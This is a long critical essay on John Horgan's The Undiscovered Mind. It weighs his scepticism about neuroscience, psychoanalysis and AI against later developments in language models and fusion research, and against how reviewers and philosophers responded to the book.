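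In a September 1998 email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon calls the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and says that in the same position he would make them again, adding, "Some people never seem to learn." But the ten-year limit was part of the forecast, and by 1967 none of the four had clearly come true. Around that time Simon also promised that machines would be able to do any work a man can do by 1985, according to American Heritage (2001). Horgan was right to hold such promises against the field, and also right to give Simon some credit, since two of the four predictions have now come true and a prediction that is decades late is still better than one that is wrong about what is possible.

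### One machine, many jobs

Hayes-Roth's point about chess programs no longer applies to the best AI. The leading systems of 2026 are large neural networks. Engineers train them to predict the next piece of text in a vast body of writing, then on tasks such as answering questions and writing code. The models can explain the story about the girl and her mother without anyone having to list the facts about umbrellas. In the 1957 speech, Simon's example of a problem beyond ordinary computing was an executive drafting a sick-leave policy, who "is searching for words, not numbers" (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2020). A chatbot can now draft such a policy in seconds. Models that work through a job step by step often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

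The same general-purpose models can do research mathematics. In July 2026 Claude Fable, which Anthropic also offers for writing and programming, helped show that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that brute force was highly unlikely to have found the counterexample, so the result differs from Deep Blue's success at chess, which relied on brute force. Mathematicians have also begun to set tests for the models. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes First Proof, a challenge that gave entrants a week to have AI solve ten research-level questions. The Washington Post (2026) reported on a second round in June.

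There are still things the models have not done. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge, said that the company's Astra model "isn't building new branches of mathematics". But Horgan's chapter was about common sense, and critics who object only that AI has not created new branches of mathematics have conceded most of his case.

Dreyfus's criticism has held up better than Horgan's. He said that rules would not produce common sense, and the machines that acquired something like it learned from examples. Rules are still useful, because a conventional program can check every step of a proof that a network proposes. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University told Quanta Magazine that companies see this combination of machine learning and mathematical precision as the key to general intelligence. Dreyfus's point about bodies also still partly holds, since a model that handles only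 text can describe how to ride a bicycle but can't ride one.

The complaint about emotion has held up less well. Engineers built models that converse, write code and prove theorems without first working out a theory of emotion. The models may have learned a good deal about emotion from the human writing they were trained on. Researchers' disdain for the subject may have held AI back in 1999, but it was not the main obstacle.

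### Whether machines have minds

The philosopher John Searle argued that a machine can match what people do without understanding any of it. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to others. People outside pass in questions and get sensible answers back, so they assume someone inside understands Chinese. The man doesn't, and Searle concluded that a computer running a program doesn't understand anything either.

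*Understanding Understanding* (2021), a rebuttal of an essay by Horgan on Searle, accepts Searle's argument against a machine that deals only in words, since such a machine has the links between words but no access to the things they refer to. It denies that the argument works against a robot that could also deal with those things. This distinction matters for today's language models, which learned mostly from text, although many now handle images as well.

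Even the robot would leave Levine's question open, because it might do everything a person does and feel nothing. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, Horgan (2026) recalls Minsky telling him in 1993 that consciousness was a "trivial" issue, merely a type of short-term memory, and that programs which let users retrace their processing are "extremely conscious". Minsky's claim has the same weakness as "pain is the firing of C-fibres", because we can agree that a program keeps excellent records and still ask whether it feels anything.

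The mathematical results of 2026 therefore don't show that machines have minds, and the failures of the 1990s didn't show that machines lacked them, since babies can't play chess or follow a story, yet few people doubt that babies have feelings.

### Whether building machines has explained ours

Simon and Newell wanted to explain human abilities as well as imitate them. They used their theorem-proving program as a theory of human reasoning, to predict how people would behave when solving the same problems. Deep Blue, by contrast, weighed 200 million outcomes a second, or 36 billion in the three minutes it had on average for a move, according to the Washington Examiner. No grandmaster plays this way, so Deep Blue's victory revealed almost nothing about how Kasparov chose his moves.

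Language models are a less clear case because they learn from what people write. But a model's knowledge is stored in a huge number of connection strengths that no one chose, and researchers have deciphered only some of them. Success at a task is also weak evidence that a machine does it the way we do, as the simulated fly with a worm's wiring showed. In his 2020 column, Horgan quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, complaining that machines need far more data than people do to learn a task. If so, they probably don't learn as we do.

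Some researchers still build programs to explain the mind. The AI researcher Stan Franklin replied to Horgan's summary of *The Undiscovered Mind* in *Sense and Nonsense* (2001). The works he cites include Newell's *Unified Theories of Cognition*, the computer proof of the Robbins conjecture, and his own software agents, one of which he and a colleague had presented as a model of consciousness. A working program shows that a theory is definite enough to run, but researchers have to compare the program with people to find out whether the brain works the same way.

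Neural networks have helped explain the mind mostly by undermining an argument that it uses rules. Newell and Simon had argued that it does because nobody could say how else a mind might work. Machines have since acquired a good deal of common sense without being given rules for it. The human mind may still use rules, but psychologists can no longer assume so for lack of an alternative.

### Horgan's later views

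Horgan is more open-minded about machines in the book's last chapter than in the seventh. In *The Future of Mind-Science* (Horgan, 2001), which reprints the last chapter, he says "it is always possible" that mind-scientists will succeed, perhaps even by building machines that "equal and surpass us in intelligence". He objects to optimists who consider this inevitable. He also suggests that mind-scientists think of themselves as engineers, who look for anything that helps with the problem at hand rather than for the final truth. AI researchers have since succeeded largely in this way.

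By December 2020 Horgan had become more pessimistic about AI. In his column that month he concluded that machines "will never equal, let alone surpass, our intelligence", which he called "my guess, and my hope". He supported this with a review that found only 15 per cent of AI studies shared their code, an analyst's doubts about 40 start-ups, and scientists' criticism of a Google program for diagnosing breast cancer. These are good reasons to distrust company announcements, but they can't show that machines will never equal human intelligence. *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* had advised aspiring prophets to "never make negative predictions", even as it made fun of the 1957 forecasts.

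Horgan gives a deeper reason in the same column, writing that he came to doubt AI as he realised that our minds "remain as mysterious as ever". He assumes that people must understand the mind before they can match it. Early AI researchers worried about this too, according to a history quoted in Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, though most expected to learn how people think within years. They never did, but the machines improved anyway. The subtitle of Horgan's book puts "replication" and "explanation" side by side, but the failure to explain the mind turned out to be a poor guide to the prospects for replicating it.

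Horgan remained sceptical after the release of ChatGPT. In *Cutting Through the ChatGPT Hype*, Horgan (2023) turned to Erik Larson, whose book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* he had cited in the column, for a "no-bullshit take". A friend urged him to try a chatbot called Pi before judging. In *Can a Chatbot Be Aware That It's Not Aware?*, Horgan (2023) reports that Pi gave a helpful answer about quantum mechanics but was so relentlessly friendly that he began to suspect it hated him.

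That November, Horgan found the contrast between himself and the machines harder to maintain. In *Free Will and ChatGPT-Me*, he repeats the charge that ChatGPT doesn't know what its words mean, then admits that the same might be true of him. He argues that he too turns prompts into predictable responses, and that it shouldn't matter that his program runs on brain cells, because "a hockey stick is a hockey stick" whether it is wood or aluminium. He narrows the gap by lowering his opinion of people rather than raising his opinion of machines. He had made a similar point in Scientific American, where *Quantum Mechanics, the Chinese Room Experiment and the Limits of Understanding* uses Searle's room to suggest that physicists, too, can manipulate symbols without understanding them.

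In January 2026, Horgan republished his 1993 profile of Minsky because "the brouhaha over artificial intelligence" kept reminding him of it. Minsky had told him that we would soon create machines that could surpass us as scientists. When Horgan objected that this would be machine science, not human science, Minsky replied, "You're a racist, in other words." Horgan does not say in the post whether he now thinks Minsky was right about the machines, and he does not take back his "never" from 2020.

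## Whether past failure shows a limit, and how critics answered

Even if Horgan was right that neuroscience, psychiatry and AI were failing in 1999, it doesn't follow that they would go on failing. His further argument for doubting their future begins in the opening pages with the survival of Freud's theory and ends in the last chapter with nuclear fusion and cancer.

### Why Freud isn't dead

Horgan first called the book *Why Freud Isn't Dead*, as he recalls in Scientific American's *Why Buddha Isn't Dead*. But according to Lehrman, he calls psychoanalysis "a profoundly flawed paradigm" and cites Freud's claim that shell-shocked soldiers were narcissists who loved themselves most and went mad when they were threatened. Horgan argues that psychoanalysis still has followers after a century of attacks because nobody has produced anything good enough to replace it. He compares it to phlogiston,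 the substance that early chemists thought burning things gave off. Chemists abandoned the idea once they had a better theory of burning. Since the study of the mind has no better theory to replace psychoanalysis, Horgan concludes that if psychoanalysis is phlogiston, "so are all its would-be successors".

Horgan thinks theories of human nature only go in and out of fashion. In his view, phrenology came back as the theory that the mind consists of modules, and eugenics came back, without most of its politics, as behavioural genetics. He also quotes the neuroscientists V. S. Ramachandran and J. J. Smythies, who contrasted biology's landmark discoveries with psychology's "embarrassingly long sequence" of theories, most of them fads that rarely outlived their inventors.

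Jacques Guy, who had worked on AI at Telstra Research Laboratories in Australia, replied with a parody in Times Higher Education. He wrote that a century of research on evolution has not got rid of creationism, so if creationism is phlogiston, Darwinism and genetics must be too. People also still believe in a flat earth and in horoscopes, but that is no reason to doubt geology or astronomy.

The parody succeeds against the argument as Horgan words it. A bad theory can survive for reasons unrelated to its rivals, and Horgan gives some himself. In *Why Freud Still Isn't Dead*, published in Scientific American, he says that Freud's essays and case studies have the depth of great literature. The literary scholar Frederick Crews, Freud's fiercest critic, suggested to him that scientists who admired Freud had been brainwashed by their own psychoanalysis.

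Horgan could repair the argument by pointing out who the believers are. Few biologists are creationists, but Horgan found admirers of Freud among leading neuroscientists. They included Floyd Bloom, who edited *Science*; Gerald Edelman, a Nobel laureate who dedicated a book about the mind to Darwin and Freud; and Kandel, who had once considered becoming an analyst. If eminent biologists dedicated their books to a creationist, outsiders would have reason to wonder about biology.

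But these scientists endorse too little of Freud to support the argument. Susan Greenfield of Oxford said she admired him as a pioneer, "above and beyond, perhaps, his specific theories". Kandel thought that everyone now accepted Freud's broad ideas, such as that much of mental life is unconscious, but that the specific ones still needed testing. He had a "gut feeling" that psychoanalysis works, but conceded that the patient's trust in the analyst might account for all its benefit.

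Even the repaired argument shows only that no successor has convinced everyone. It can't show that the successors are as bad as psychoanalysis, because each has its own evidence, such as the trials at the centre of the dispute over antidepressants. Horgan later extended the argument to every rival "from behaviorism to psychopharmacology", and Crews replied in *Why Freud Should Be Dead*. Horgan made the argument again in *Why Freud Still Isn't Dead*, after Crews died.

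### Too many findings and no genius

Horgan's next reason for doubt is the "anti-progress" of neuroscience, where each discovery seems to make the whole harder to see. In the last chapter he argues that Freud could build a unified theory largely because scientists in his day knew so little, while anyone who tries now must cope with "an astronomical number of findings", many with contradictory implications.

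Horgan's own example from physics counts against treating past failure as a limit. In the 1950s particle accelerators seemed to produce a new particle almost daily, and theorists could not put them in order. Then Murray Gell-Mann sorted the particles by their shared properties, which he could do only because so many had been found. He and another physicist later showed independently that many of them are made of quarks. Horgan replies that particle physics is "a child's game", a jigsaw of ten pieces, compared with neuroscience. He may be right, but the greater number of findings in neuroscience doesn't tell us whether they fit together.

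Neuroscientists had similar hopes for the data they were collecting. Friston compared the catalogue of active brain regions to the data on animals that Darwin patiently gathered. Kandel told Horgan that most sciences alternate between becoming more complex and more unified, and that neuroscience was "in an age of splitting". If Kandel was right, Horgan mistook a phase for a permanent condition, but Kandel could not know that unification would follow.

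Kandel also expected someone to arrive with "a remarkable insight" that would move the field in an unexpected direction. Howard Gardner, a Harvard psychologist, was just as confident: "It has happened. It will happen." He was thinking of people like Noam Chomsky and Jean Piaget, who he thought had advanced the study of the mind even if they weren't always right. Horgan calls this the myth of the scientific saviour. James Gleick's biography of the physicist Richard Feynman argues that there are now so many brilliant scientists that it is hard for any of them to stand out, and Horgan borrows this point. He adds that they have less left to discover, because Newton, Darwin and Einstein "solved the easy problems".

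Horgan is right that no field can count on a genius. He also repeats his argument from *The End of Science* that great scientists leave less for their successors to discover. That argument suits physics better than the study of the mind, which Newton's work left untouched. According to Kirkus Reviews, *The Undiscovered Mind* says that the sciences of the mind "have hardly made a start". If so, they can't be short of things to discover. Horgan could still say that the remaining problems are too hard, but the achievements of Newton and Einstein are no evidence for that.

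### More is different

Horgan also doubts that a theory of neurons would be the right kind of theory. He relies on "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the Princeton physicist Philip Anderson. Particle physicists had annoyed Anderson by claiming that their work was the most fundamental in science and that everything else was "details". He accepted that the same basic laws govern all matter, including our brains. But someone who knows those laws can't work out how water behaves, let alone how a person does. Anderson thought of reality as a series of partly independent levels. He wrote that each one requires "entirely new laws, concepts, and generalizations" and that psychology "is not applied biology".

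Horgan uses this against Francis Crick, who had written that our joys, memories and sense of free will are no more than the behaviour of nerve cells. He grants that Crick is right "in a sense", but says that explaining the mind by neurons has given us little more insight than explaining it by quarks. This is an exaggeration, because Kandel measured what a sea snail's neurons release and used the results to explain how the snail learns to ignore a jet of water, which nobody could have explained with quarks.

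Lehrman thinks Anderson refutes reductionism, but Anderson denied only that scientists who know the basic laws can reconstruct everything else from them. He expected scientists to find new laws at every level. Physicists in his own field had explained superconductivity, the complete loss of electrical resistance in some very cold metals, with concepts that particle physics doesn't contain. His essay is therefore a reason to look for laws of psychology directly, without waiting for neuroscientists to supply them, rather than a reason to think that there are none. It also weakens Horgan's complaint that neuroscience has no unifying theory. If the mind has several levels, we should expect several theories of it, much as LeDoux suggested.

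### Fusion, cancer and "may be"

Horgan offers two counterexamples to the optimists' view that enough effort and money would inevitably bring success. Physicists knew the principles of nuclear fusion by the 1930s and had designed bombs based on them by the late 1940s, but never built the cheap, clean reactors they had expected. Cancer researchers had learned a great deal about how tumours arise since President Nixon declared a "war on cancer" in 1971, but still had not found a cure. Horgan thinks cancer may be the better comparison, because people want a cure too much to give up.

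The examples show that success isn't inevitable, but they are weak evidence that the study of the mind will fail. Physicists understood fusion but could not control it, whereas Horgan's main complaint about neuroscientists is that they don't understand the mind. Fusion research has also advanced. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, although that is still far from a power station. The lack of a single "cure for cancer" is a misleading test because cancer is many diseases, and by 1999 doctors could cure most cases of testicular cancer and childhood leukaemia.

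Horgan's conclusion is more cautious than his examples. He writes that "there may be no unifying insight that transforms chaos into order", and recommends "hopeful skepticism", which means remembering how often mind-science has misled us and how little it has accomplished, while remaining open to genuine advances. He worries about what the philosopher Isaiah Berlin called "terrible simplifiers", despots with one all-embracing vision who get their power from our desire for answers.

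Others have stated Horgan's conclusion more strongly than he does. Mars Hill Audio (2000), summarising an interview with him, says he thinks a unified theory of the mind is "likely impossible". Lehrman, who admires the book, says Horgan concludes that natural science alone can "never" explain consciousness. Guy, who detests the book, calls it absurd to suggest that neuroscientists "can never become real scientists".

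Horgan's evidence of past failure shows that these fields may be limited, but not that they are likely to be or that they will never succeed. Guy agrees that neuroscience is still a craft, but points out that mathematics began as bean counting and statistics as gambling. But astrology is thousands of years old and never became a science, so a field with a long, unpromising start may or may not become one. AI's record was as discouraging as that of any field in the book, yet a generation later engineers had built machines with much of the common sense that Horgan found missing.

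Guy also accuses Horgan of confusing theories with knowledge. Horgan writes that, according to the philosopher Karl Popper, we can only disprove theories, never prove them, and adds, "All knowledge is thus tentative, provisional." Guy calls this a misinterpretation and wonders whether it is ignorance or a trick. His objection fails because Popper did regard scientific knowledge as conjecture, and Horgan disagrees with Popper about this. Lehrman quotes Horgan as saying that the knowledge gained by physics, astronomy and biology is "not provisional but permanent and absolute".

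Guy would have done better to object that this standard is too high. Newton's theory of gravity is one of Horgan's examples of good science, yet Einstein replaced it. A theory of the mind could likewise be a success and still need replacing.

### Interviews and portraits

Much of Horgan's evidence comes from conversations, and reviewers disagreed about what it was worth. Guy calls the people in the book "caricatures, painted puppets". He complains that he learned from the book how Goldman-Rakic dresses but "nothing substantial of her work". This is unfair, since Horgan describes her experiment step by step. Guy also says that the chapters on therapy and drugs contain "not one set of figures or statistics", but one of them gives the number of electroshock patients who stayed well and the textbook percentages for schizophrenia. He correctly faults Horgan for saying that "bell curve" refers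 to a graph of IQ scores, when statisticians use the term for any distribution of that shape.

The psychiatrist who worried that patients would stop taking their medicine thought Horgan had documented his arguments meticulously, with 63 pages of notes and references. But the reviewer grew tired of Horgan's snide descriptions of people, and knew a colleague who had bought the book for the gossip.

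Readers can use the notes to check a quotation or look up a trial, but not to tell whether the people and studies Horgan chose are typical. In the *Wilson Quarterly*, Ann Finkbeiner shares his suspicion that there may be no unifying insight, but suspects that he went looking for limits and found them. She writes that we distrust scientists who work this way and should distrust science writers who do too. Horgan says openly that he wanted to redress a balance, because authors usually write about mind-science "in a celebratory rather than a critical mode". This is a reasonable aim for one book among many, but people who read only this one will get mainly the case against the field.

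Interviews are good evidence of what scientists believe and are willing to admit, but they don't reliably show how many colleagues agree, and they provide very little evidence about whether a problem can be solved. Kandel was giving expert testimony when he told Horgan that nobody knew how the brain stores a memory. He was expressing a hope when he said that someone would eventually have the insight the field needed.

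Horgan cites a count by three psychologists, who searched four leading psychology journals for references to neuroscience and found that these had not increased to match the enormous growth in neuroscience research. This is better evidence that the two fields had little to do with each other than any single interview could be, because an interview can't show how common something is.

In his last chapter, Horgan admires the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who was content to "multiply case histories and leave the theorizing to others". But he then objects that case histories can "obfuscate and subvert the truth", as happened with Phineas Gage and with Freud's patients. Horgan's own portraits of scientists could mislead readers in the same way.

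### Reviews and the 2001 symposium

Most press reviewers liked the book. Salon thought Horgan argued convincingly that science was not close to explaining the mind, but found his treatment of individual fields "once-over-lightly". Kirkus Reviews called the book "an overall useful exercise" and didn't think Horgan was attacking the professions for fun. BookPage enjoyed his "swashbuckling path" through them.

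In the *Wall Street Journal*, Jim Holt praised the vignettes in which researchers are "caught thinking out loud", and in the *Chicago Tribune*, Abraham Verghese called the book "well-researched and important". The publisher chose both remarks to advertise the paperback, so they may not reflect the whole of either review. It also quoted praise from the psychiatrist Walter Brown, but Horgan had publicised Brown's proposal to try placebos first.

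Reviewers disagreed about whether the book offers any hope. Finkbeiner found plenty of grounds for scepticism "and none for hope". Horgan told a literary agent who wanted a positive message, "I don't do upside." But Publishers Weekly thought he ended optimistically, with the idea that we can have epiphanies beyond the reach of science.

The book's last scene makes that hard to believe. At a restaurant during a 1994 conference on consciousness in Tucson, Horgan puts on goggles that flash lights and headphones that play pulsing tones. He feels a great revelation coming. Then someone shouts that they should send a photograph of him to his boss at *Scientific American*, and he realises his mouth is open.

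Readers also disagreed about what Horgan thinks the mind is. According to Mars Hill Audio, he argues that "mind" is not reducible to "brain". I. M. Oderberg, reviewing the book for the Theosophical magazine *Sunrise*, complains that he believes the mind is "unquestionably a byproduct of the brain". Both readings have some basis, because Horgan accepts that we are packs of neurons but doubts that describing the neurons will explain us.

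Philosophers discussed the book too. *Philosophy of Science* published a two-page review by Norman Levitt of Rutgers University, *John Horgan, The Undiscovered Mind* (2000). The journal *Brain and Mind* held a symposium that included Horgan's summary of the book and an introduction by Bickle (2001), *Book Symposium on John Horgan's The Undiscovered Mind*. The commentators included Hardcastle (2001), in *A View from Within*; Symons (2001), in *What Can Neuroscience Explain?*; and the AI researcher Franklin.

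Symons cites Levine's 1983 paper and "Quining Qualia" by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, among other works. Dennett denies that experiences have the private, indescribable qualities that many philosophers attribute to them. If he is right, Levine's question about why pain hurts may rest on a mistake, and neuroscientists would have no such gap to close.

Symons also cites two researchers who had worked on the binding problem. The psychologist Anne Treisman proposed that we join an object's features, such as its colour and shape, by attending to its location. The neuroscientist Semir Zeki argued that the visual cortex combines information in several stages. Hubel had asked where the brain assembles the bouncing red ball, and on Zeki's account this need not happen in a single place. Neither proposal solved the problem, but Horgan was unfair to compare researchers with such ideas to a child who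 has taken a radio apart and has "no idea" how to rebuild it.

Horgan replied to the commentators in the seven-page *John Horgan Responds* (2001). Looking back in Scientific American on complaints that he had been too critical of mind-science, he wrote that he "probably wasn't critical enough".
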